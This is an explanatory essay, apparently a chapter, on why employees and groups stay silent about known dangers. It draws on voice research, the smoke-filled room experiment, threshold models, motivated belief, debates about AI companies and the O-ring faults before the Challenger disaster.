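Evidence on voice in general suggests that committed employees speak up more than uncommitted ones, whereas the worked example assumed that they raise fewer alarms. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that people who identify more strongly with their organization speak up more. Identifying with an organization means treating membership in it as part of who you are. Chamberlin and colleagues also found that engagement and a feeling of responsibility were among the most important predictors of voice.

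Managers who take a challenge as a sign of disloyalty may therefore often be wrong. The evidence for this is weaker for warnings than for proposals, since Chamberlin and colleagues found that the links with commitment and felt responsibility differ significantly between the two. When employees report both their own loyalty and how often they speak up, their answers may also partly reflect how they like to see themselves.

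Strong identification could still lead people to hide problems from outsiders. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied unethical pro-organizational behavior, which is wrongdoing meant to help one's employer, such as withholding negative information about a product from customers. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to behave this way if they also believed firmly in returning favors. The results did not support a general effect of identification. The researchers suggested that such employees might expect a later reward, which would make their behavior similar to commitment signaling. Harun and Taib's *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, examines the influence of unethical leaders, so it doesn't establish what identification does by itself.

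Loyalty may make an employee more willing to take a problem to her boss but less willing to report it outside the company. This is a serious drawback when people outside the company must act to prevent harm, such as customers who need to unplug their heaters.

### Teams in which speaking feels safe

Edmondson studied 51 teams to see whether people's expectations about one another affect what they will discuss. After interviews and observation, she surveyed the teams, asking, for example, whether a team held mistakes against the people who made them. Outside observers rated the teams' performance. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behavior, such as discussing errors, asking for help and seeking feedback, and teams that did more of this performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning behavior once she accounted for psychological safety.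 These findings are correlational, and success might also make a team feel safe.

A good relationship with a manager may not be enough to get concerns raised or accepted. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that employees with strong relationships with their leaders did not speak up more with challenging messages, and that leaders were not more receptive to them. The researchers had predicted both, and the model similarly implies that a trusted employee can risk raising an alarm. One possible reason for the result is that a close relationship gives an employee more to lose. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, that also link silence to a sense of powerlessness.

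### From everyday problems to dangerous ones

Exhaustion may also explain why some employees stay silent. In *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and colleagues (2025) pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that burnout is more strongly associated with silence than with voice. Most of the evidence concerns emotional exhaustion, and it doesn't show whether exhaustion makes people quiet or keeping quiet exhausts them. If exhaustion does make people quiet, long hours could lead to fewer warnings, even from employees who don't care how committed they look.

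Little of this research concerns catastrophic risks. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, people most often felt unable to raise the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), problems with how the organization worked (35%) and pay (27.5%). Physical danger was not among the eight main categories.

*Analysis of the Current Situation and Influencing Factors of Nurses' Voice Behavior*, a recent survey of nurses in neonatal intensive care units in Sichuan, found an average score of 21.26 for proposing improvements and 20.26 for warning of harm. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the nurses rated their own behavior. The scores still suggest some reluctance to warn, even where a mistake could kill a patient.

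## Why a group of worried people can look calm

Most of the studies above examined what one employee does with one concern, but at a meeting employees also watch each other. Suppose three engineers at the heater company have each found a scorched casing. When the manager asks about the schedule, each hears the other two say it is fine. All three may leave less worried than they arrived, although three scorched casings are much stronger evidence of danger than one.

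### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people respond to a possible fire when they have company. Gizmodo's *Watch People Try to Act Cool in a Room Filling With Smoke* describes how the researchers left male Columbia University students in a room to fill out a questionnaire. Within a minute, smoke began pouring from a vent in the wall. Of the students who sat alone, 75% went out and reported the smoke.

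Students were less likely to report the smoke when they had company. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that applies the experiment to AI, Yudkowsky (2017) writes that only three of eight groups of three students (38%) reported it. The other five groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned, only 10% reported the smoke.

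The 38% understates the effect, because a group needed only one of its three members to report the smoke. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Assuming members acted independently, a 38% group rate means each had about a 15% chance of reporting the smoke, which is close to the result with the actors. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop from 98% to 38%.

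The presence of others could have kept a student in his seat in two ways. Seeing two others calmly filling out forms, he may have concluded that the smoke was harmless, or he may have suspected a fire but stayed because running out would look foolish. In both cases, he became one more calm person for the others to see. The experiment can't separate reassurance from embarrassment, because the same companions could have caused both. Grace (2021), replying to Yudkowsky, reports that Latané and Darley favored reassurance and that students who stayed said it probably hadn't been smoke. But embarrassed students might have said the same afterwards. A hidden button for reporting the smoke would have removed the embarrassment without removing the reassurance.

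Some students may also have left the reporting to someone else. Latané and Darley tested this in another experiment, in which students heard someone have an apparent seizure and couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. According to FORRT's open textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*, they attributed the slower responses of people in groups partly to "diffusion of responsibility", the assumption that someone else will step in.

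Yudkowsky wrote that he had read several replications and variations of the smoke experiment, and that they clearly showed the effect. The video Gizmodo discusses shows similar behavior, but it is a re-creation for the camera, not a controlled test.

None of the students had a manager to impress, so groups can fall silent without anyone signaling commitment. But signaling could make the silence worse. At the heater company's planning meeting, two employees who sound confident to please the manager have the same effect as the two actors, and may quiet a third who doesn't care about promotion.

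### Private doubts and public agreement

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something, but each thinks the others do not. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea, traces it to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s. Group members make this mistake because they overestimate how much other people's calm reveals about what those people think.

Suppose one of the three engineers thinks there is a 30% chance that the heater is dangerous. She assumes that each colleague would look worried 70% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. When both look calm, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to about 5%. But she hasn't considered that her colleagues might be hiding their worries, as she knows she is. If each would look worried only 10% of the time if the heater were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe, their calm should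 lower her estimate only to about 28%.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want because of social or political pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. People can falsify their preferences even without pluralistic ignorance. All three engineers might know that the others have doubts, and each might still refuse to speak first. An anonymous poll would correct a false belief about what colleagues think, but it might do little for people who already know what their colleagues think and are afraid to speak first.

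Company boards provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board but are not part of its management. The directors came from more than 200 midsized public corporations, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. When a company was performing poorly, they tended to underestimate how far their fellow directors shared their concerns about its strategy. That made them less likely to voice those concerns in meetings, and the board less likely to change course. In a survey, though, directors of struggling companies might claim more doubt than they felt in order to seem perceptive, which would exaggerate the gap between private and apparent opinion.

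The problem was smaller on boards whose outside directors had similar backgrounds and more friendships with one another, even though people often blame silence on groups being too close. Benoît Monin, a psychologist quoted in the Review, concluded that social ties can increase or reduce doubt, and researchers had not yet worked out when each happens. Friends may find it easier to guess what the others really think, but may also have more to lose by disagreeing.

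The Review also describes a small public health charity in Denver that wanted the city to legalize needle exchange. In the mid-1990s, one outspoken board member proposed running an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the vice president, and the seven other members were uncomfortable, but none of them objected during months of meetings about how to do it. Seawell recalled, "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did." When she finally spoke up, several others quickly agreed. The dispute that followed started the decline that ended the charity, so the members had some reason to fear open disagreement.

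### How one person can end a silence

Some people will speak up alone, while others will do so only after many people have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the model also covers strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

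Suppose all 100 employees of the heater company privately want production to stop. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must object before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 objects first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Their two objections bring in the employee with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have objected.

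If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the employee with a threshold of 1, the protest ends after one person objects, because nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A manager would see a united workforce in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, so Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

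The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have spoken by time *t*. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning everyone whose threshold has been reached has already spoken. Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased their standard deviation, the number of people who acted rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

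Friendships can also affect whether someone speaks up. Someone with a threshold of 50% stays quiet when 48 of 100 people have spoken. But suppose 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends have spoken, and she gives friends twice the weight of strangers. To her it seems that 52.5% have spoken, so she speaks up too.

In the model, a silence can last for years and end in days. In the group with one objector, everyone else could wait indefinitely for a second. If the most reluctant employee, whose threshold is 99, accidentally sends her doubts to the whole company, two people are on record. Both employees with a threshold of 2 then speak up, and two more people join in every round after that. If each round takes an hour, all 100 have objected about two days after the accident, although nobody has learned anything new about the heater. Kuran similarly argued that a government that looks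 unshakeable can lose its support after events that are trivial in themselves make the opposition look slightly larger.

Such accidents may make large groups less fragile than Granovetter's example suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with the critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time, participation became almost universal within 25 rounds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable, partly because there were fewer chances for someone to act out of turn. A silence might therefore last longer in a ten-person team than across a large company. However, simulated people could freely become inactive again, whereas an employee who speaks too early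 may be unable to take it back.

Granovetter did not test the model against data in his article, as Macy and Evtushenko point out. An observer usually can't measure thresholds before anyone speaks, and afterwards some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome. The model also applies equally to false alarms, because it doesn't depend on whether the heater is dangerous.

### Whether AI can have a fire alarm

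Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, used the smoke-filled room to argue that there would never be a clear signal to start worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In his view, a fire alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows it is time to leave and knows that the others know, so nobody looks foolish for going. People respond more readily to alarms than to smoke coming from under a door, he wrote, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of a fire. He concluded that people in a smoky room mistake their worry about what others will think for uncertainty about the fire.

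He gave several reasons to expect no such alarm for AGI:

- People can explain away any achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.
- Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it.
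- Skeptical researchers said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools. By then it would be nearly finished.

Yudkowsky also suspected that some of the experts' public confidence was for show. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that the odds are the same but everyone else agrees that acting is right. If acting then feels much easier, they were hesitating because of other people's opinions.

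Yudkowsky's prediction that people would not agree on a decisive milestone has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, notes that AI has now passed many proposed milestones, including winning at Go and passing a Turing test, but most people took none of them as a sign that AGI was imminent. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he later wrote that, according to friends, people outside the industry say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first hear of the extinction risk. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. Outsiders have no standing in the industry to protect, but they also know less about AI, so we can't tell from the anecdote which difference explains their reaction.

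Grace agrees that fear of judgment makes people less cautious, but expects it to slow a group's response without stopping it. She also doubts that it is the main influence on how people respond to risk, because many people openly hold worries that others ridicule. In her experience, groups recognize a danger gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person thinks it might be smoke, and someone gets up to look. One of her examples is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A few scientists worried about some experiments, and concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists objected throughout. Grace chose examples she knew something about, so they show that concern can spread without an alarm, but not how often it does.

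Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms. In one filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and readily left when a person in a vest told them to. Grace thinks alarms help partly by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, and partly by giving people a reason to leave other than their own fear, such as a university's rules or an unbearable noise. A rule might help the heater engineer in the same way. If everyone had to report every scorch mark, the manager would learn nothing about her loyalty from her report.

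The film with the actors is weak evidence against Yudkowsky. He thinks an alarm creates common knowledge, but the actors prevented this by ignoring the alarm. The original experiment supports Grace's claim that inaction isn't uniform, because three of the eight groups reported the smoke. It doesn't establish whether fear of judgment is the main cause of inaction. It also lasted only minutes, whereas people have argued publicly about AI for years.

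The threshold model supports Grace's view that a silence can end without a single agreed alarm, because one more person speaking up may be enough to end it. More than 1,100 AI company employees spoke out together in an open letter in July 2026, without an agreed sign that AGI was near. But the letter doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed that open concern might become acceptable shortly before AGI arrived. He worried that by then it would be too late to help much.

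## How displayed optimism becomes sincere belief

The engineers who told their manager that the heater schedule was fine were each hiding a worry. Suppose one of them stops worrying over the following weeks. She has said at several meetings that the schedule is fine and has talked herself into blaming a bad batch of plastic. By launch day, she would put the heater in her own child's bedroom. She now has a motivated belief, which is a sincere belief held partly because holding it is pleasant or useful.

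A worry the engineer has lost is harder to detect than one she is hiding, because her private notes now agree with what she says in meetings, and even an anonymous poll would record her as confident. It is also harder to remedy. A promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up helps people who have something to say, but this engineer would still say the heater is safe, and she would see no reason to run ten more overnight.

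### Why denial can spread

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, shows how a whole group could come to ignore bad news without anyone putting pressure on anyone else. In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. They therefore have nothing to learn from watching each other, which rules out the mistaken inferences behind pluralistic ignorance. Each member chooses whether to put effort into the project (*e* = 1) or not (*e* = 0). Effort costs *c*, and the project later pays each member

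*U* = *θ* × [*αe* + (1 − *α*)*ē*]

Here *ē* is the average effort of the other members, and *α* is the weight of a member's own effort in her payoff. The value of the project, *θ*, is *θ*H if the news is good and *θ*L if it is bad.

While they wait for the result, people enjoy expecting a gain and suffer from expecting a loss. The number *s* measures the strength of these feelings, so someone who expects to lose 8 suffers a further 8*s* in dread. A member who receives bad news can accept it, or ignore it and feel hopeful for a while. If she ignores it, she will later waste effort on a project she should have abandoned.

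Suppose the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and the probability of good news (*q*) is 80%. Effort costs 1, *α* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.25. The table shows what an engineer can expect after bad news.

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues ignore the news |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| She ignores it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Ignoring the news costs her 3 in either column, 1 for the effort and 2 for the damage her own work does to her. The emotional benefit depends on her colleagues. If they have stopped work, accepting the news is painless, and ignoring it would give her 2.5 in pleasant expectations. That is less than 3, so she accepts it. If they carry on, they will cost her 8 whatever she does, and knowing this adds 2 in dread. Ignoring the news spares her the dread and gives her 1.5 in hope. The total of 3.5 is more than 3, so she ignores it too. (Her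 hope is weaker in this case because she knows that she would feel optimistic whatever the news had been.)

Denial is contagious in the model when *θ*L is negative, which means that people who carry on after bad news harm the others. If the project is still worth something to the group after bad news, a colleague's denial makes the truth easier to accept. For acceptance and denial both to be stable in the same group, the harm also has to be large enough:

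(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L)

The right-hand side is the harm that colleagues in denial do to each member. She can avoid thinking about this harm only by joining them in denial. The left-hand side reflects the temptation to believe good news regardless of what colleagues do. In the example, the two sides are 4 and 8. The members' sensitivity to hope and dread must also fall in a middle range, here between about 0.21 and 0.30. Two companies with the same product, staff and test results could then respond to bad news in opposite ways.

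The model predicts more denial where people have a lot at stake in the group's success and can't easily leave. With the same numbers, an engineer working alone (*α* = 1) would get −8.5 from ignoring the news and 0 from accepting it, so she would accept it. Bénabou also expects denial to spread mainly from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs if a manager invests too optimistically, while a manager loses little if workers try too hard.

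Denial makes the members worse off overall when *θ*L is negative. In the example, it leaves each of them 9.5 worse off after bad news and 1 worse off after good news, which they can't fully trust. Once they have committed to the project, though, a colleague who reminds them of the bad news only spoils their hopes, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. The members would have gained by agreeing beforehand to protect dissenters.

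Experiments support the assumption that people resist bad news about themselves. In two studies that Bénabou cites, participants received information about their rank on an intelligence test and were paid for estimating that rank accurately. They adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. This bias disappeared when the ranks were random.

The evidence from companies is more indirect, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. He cited research on managers who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. People who were only pretending to be optimistic would probably not have risked their own money.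 But people who already believed house prices would rise may also have been more likely to take jobs in the mortgage business.

### Persuading yourself in order to persuade others

People might also deceive themselves because sincere believers are more convincing, as the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this idea with 288 people, who first took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before these meetings, everyone privately estimated how likely they were to be in the top two, and an honest estimate gave them the best chance of a prize.

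Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so the right average was 50%, and most of the overconfidence had nothing to do with persuasion. The difference stopped being statistically significant without one very pessimistic person in the comparison group, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

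Confidence also made people more persuasive. Before the meetings, the researchers gave each persuader a hint about the result. The hint was wrong a quarter of the time, so some people gained or lost confidence by chance. Each additional percentage point of a persuader's confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about 0.3 points, even though persuaders could say only one sentence. In a similar experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others also searched for information in ways that were more likely to bring them good news.

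Experienced speakers persuade themselves too. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions where sides are assigned at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, but before speaking, the debaters judged how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion about free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned the share of Britons who saw more disadvantages than advantages in the passport-free Schengen area. The two sides' answers differed by 7.2 percentage points on average (0.26 standard deviations), each leaning toward the facts that would help its case. They also differed by 5.9 points (0.23 standard deviations) on how likely one side was to win most of the debates in other rooms. The researchers found no clear effect of the assigned side on how debaters divided money between charities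 before the debate.

Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly reduce these differences. At the two tournaments where the researchers checked again the next day, the factual gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts, but just as biased about their side's chances. The bias seems to arise partly because debaters spend their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side and then don't correct for this.

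A company that asks an engineer to present the case for a launch may therefore change her mind, even if she did not choose the task. The effect is modest, though. Averaged over all three measures, it was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The 7.2-point gap is between people who argued opposite sides, so each side moved only about half that much. The experiments don't show whether months of arguing for a product would shift beliefs more than 15 minutes of preparation did, or how much those months would change someone's estimate of a 2% risk.

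### Standing by a decision

People may also defend a plan because they approved it. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action when you are personally responsible for it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with business students who played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Students who had made the first choice themselves, and then learned it had gone badly, gave the failing part more money in the next round than other students did. The usual explanation is that cutting its funding would have meant admitting a mistake.

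Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more when a project was more promising. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a database entry named after Staw's paper, lists that failed replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

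*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that participants were more likely to persist with a task if they believed a partner could see their decision. The researchers had not predicted this effect, so it needs to be replicated. If the effect holds up, the persistence looks more like a signal of commitment than a change in belief, because a person can keep working on a project she has privately given up on.

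### When doubters leave

An organization can become more optimistic even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Of 100 qualified engineers, 25 put the chance at 2%, 50 put it at 10% and 25 put it at 18%, so they are right on average. The 25 most worried engineers refuse to join the company, and half of those who said 10% join but leave within a year. The 50 who remain put the chance at 6% on average, even though they are all sincere and none of them has ignored any evidence.

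This selection can happen without a policy of avoiding doubters. Bénabou cites a model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it, because such employees are easier to motivate and coordinate. Selection can also remove the people who would have spoken up first. In Granovetter's group of 100, the other 99 would have stayed silent if the one employee willing to object alone had resigned.

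Kovarik's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, posted on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI. If a company cared only about money, going bankrupt would be as bad for it as the end of the world. It would therefore accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a guaranteed loss of a fifth of its market share. Kovarik argues that a company could act this way even if nearly all its employees would rather lose the market share. It might hire people who sincerely underestimate the risk, or it might replace anyone who refuses to take part, so that refusing alone achieves nothing.

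The company might also divide information so that nobody sees the whole danger. At the heater company, one team might know that a casing scorched, another that the supplier had changed the plastic, and a third that customers leave the heater on overnight. None of these facts is very alarming alone. No one needs to plan this. Kovarik presents these mechanisms as proof that such a company is possible, but doesn't claim that they are the main influences on real AI companies.

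A commenter who works at OpenAI agreed about selection but doubted much of the rest. The commenter said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that others leave because they are stressed or feel sidelined. The commenter thought that dividing information between teams was probably not a major reason why employees aren't worried, although teams in large companies rarely talk to each other anyway. The commenter also thought that the company did not really fire people for caring about extinction, with one possible and complicated exception. Another participant replied that if worried people stay away or leave after being sidelined, the company is in effect filtering them out. This is one employee's impression of one lab, but it suggests selection could work mostly through people's own choices.

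The same commenter guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff did not take the risk of extinction seriously. Someone else found this strange, since lab heads keep saying publicly that AI could cause extinction. The employee answered that leaders find it very hard to make staff believe particular things, and that for most people a job is just a job. If so, beliefs don't always spread downward as Bénabou's model predicts. Many employees may also be indifferent to the danger and think about it too rarely to need to deny it.

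Another objection in the comments is that employees may support risky work because they think a less responsible company would take over if theirs failed. That can be a good reason, but the commenter who raised it was troubled that people at many AI companies believe this about their own employer. If the staff of two rivals each think their company would use power better than the other, at least one group is wrong. The belief is also convenient because it lets people keep a job they like.

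### Telling justified optimism from motivated optimism

Optimists are sometimes right. The engineers who stay at the heater company may know more about its plastics than those who left, and a team that dwelt on every possible failure would never attempt anything difficult. In Bénabou's model, a group can also benefit from ignoring bad news. Suppose the project in the earlier example is worth 2 after bad news instead of −10. An engineer who keeps working puts in 1, but her own effort returns only 0.4 to her, or 0.5 counting the pleasure of expecting it. If everyone is realistic, they all stop and get nothing, whereas if everyone ignores the bad news, each puts in 1 and gets back 2. Bénabou calls this valuable group morale and gives team sports and political campaigns as examples. He warns that the same can-do optimism may help a company get started and then endanger it when it takes on riskier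 projects.

The effect of optimism also depends on what people are optimistic about. Believing that a team can meet a hard deadline may help the team meet it, but believing that a plastic casing won't catch fire doesn't make a fire less likely.

Personal stakes can show that someone is sincere, but not that she is right. The managers who bought houses at the peak were presumably sincere, and they were wrong. How people respond to evidence is a better guide. Before a safety test, each engineer could write down how much a pass would lower her estimate of the risk and how much a failure would raise it. If she adjusts her estimate as promised after a pass but finds reasons to dismiss a failure, her optimism is probably motivated. Refusing an inexpensive test that could change the decision is another warning sign. In the intelligence studies that Bénabou cites, a significant share of participants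 paid to avoid learning their exact score.

The company could also show the same evidence to people who have nothing to gain from the launch. Schwardmann and colleagues also put the debates' factual questions to the judges, who weren't arguing for either side. The judges' answers gave them about a 69% chance of winning the accuracy prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. Engineers from another product team could review the heater evidence, although they might disagree simply because they know less about the heater.

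To separate selection from self-persuasion, the company would need to follow the same people over time. It could ask employees to estimate the risk when they join, every year after that, and when they leave. If the average falls while individual answers stay the same, the worried people are leaving or no longer joining. If individual answers fall without any reassuring new evidence, people are probably persuading themselves. Neither result would prove that the remaining staff are too optimistic. To test that, the company could ask for predictions it can check within weeks, such as how many of the next 20 test heaters will scorch, and see whether those with the most to gain from the launch tend to guess too low.

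## How NASA came to accept known faults before Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles to faults that its engineers had known about for years. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died. Investigators published many of the memos, slides and e-mails that engineers and managers wrote before the accidents, and later testimony. These records make it possible to trace how people came to accept each fault and to examine whether a wish to look committed contributed.

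### How burned seals became acceptable

Two solid-fuel rockets, called boosters, helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the burning gas, and the second was a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to damage the rings at all.

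In a 1977 test, engineers filled a rocket case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor, and the joint opened slightly when it should have closed tighter. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the design. The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and the damage began with the second flight.

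| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Reason for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | None; the top-level review before the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Hot gas eroded two primary rings | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot got past several primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring | The exposure was short and the joint had a backup |
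| April 1985 | One primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inches | Engineers blamed a leak test and raised its pressure |

The margin in the second row was only about 5%, and the damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. The calculation was based on the assumption that the primary ring would seal. The third row relied on the backup ring, although NASA had officially concluded in December 1982 that the backup might not work once the joint opened.

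At first, NASA treated any burning of the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters as a fault. By 1984 it accepted burning up to a calculated limit, and later reviews often dismissed the damage because it was "within the data base", meaning it resembled damage on earlier flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed when a commissioner suggested that NASA's limits had risen along with the damage. Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, a term writers now also apply to AI systems.

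A safety check caused some of the damage. Technicians tested whether a primary ring could seal by blowing air into the joint. From 1984 they used a higher pressure so that the putty protecting the rings couldn't hide a leak. The air left holes in the putty, which later let jets of hot gas through to the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had a problem with the joints between segments, but more than half of the later ones did. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it.

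People at both organizations kept raising the problem. In July 1985, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the fault or justify flying with it, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. That same month, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team working on the seals. Yet in December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, which would have ended the flight-by-flight reviews before anyone had fixed the joint. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the commissioners he wanted to close it "because I was asked to do it".

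### What a safe flight shows about risk

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers were much closer. Two of the program's 113 flights through Columbia's last mission ended in disaster. At the managers' figure, the chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million.

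Feynman thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding. Or they might have sincerely believed their estimate, which would mean that they were barely communicating with their own engineers. They relied partly on the argument that the shuttle had flown with the same risk before and come back.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much a safe return should have reassured them. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineers' figure is right and a 50% chance that the managers' figure is. The average risk is then about 0.50% per flight. After one safe flight, the chance that the engineers are right is

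(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99999) ≈ 49.7%

so the estimated risk is still about 0.50%. Even after 24 safe flights, the number that preceded Challenger's last launch, it should fall only to 0.44%. A dangerous shuttle would usually survive that many flights too.

This calculation is based only on whether the shuttle came back. Suppose that half of all flights would return with burned rings if the engineers were right, but only one in twenty if the managers were. A single safe return with a burned ring should then raise the chance that the engineers are right from 50% to 91%, and the estimated risk to 0.91%. The same flight could make a manager feel safer when it should have nearly doubled the estimated risk. The size of the increase depends on these invented figures, but any damage that is more common in a dangerous design than in a safe one is evidence of danger, even if everyone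 lands safely.

Officials also found it reassuring that the damage was shallow. Before Challenger's last flight, they noted that earlier erosion had reached only a third of a ring's radius, while a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Even if the bridge stands, its design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

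Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission, with the same decisions but a different outcome in each version. They judged the manager about as favorably when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and less favorably when the mission had failed. In another experiment, people controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who didn't. The experiments suggest that people can mistake a near miss for a success even when they have no schedule to keep and nobody to please. They don't establish how strong the effect was at NASA, because participants couldn't inspect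 a burned O-ring or talk to the engineer who found it.

### The night before Challenger's launch

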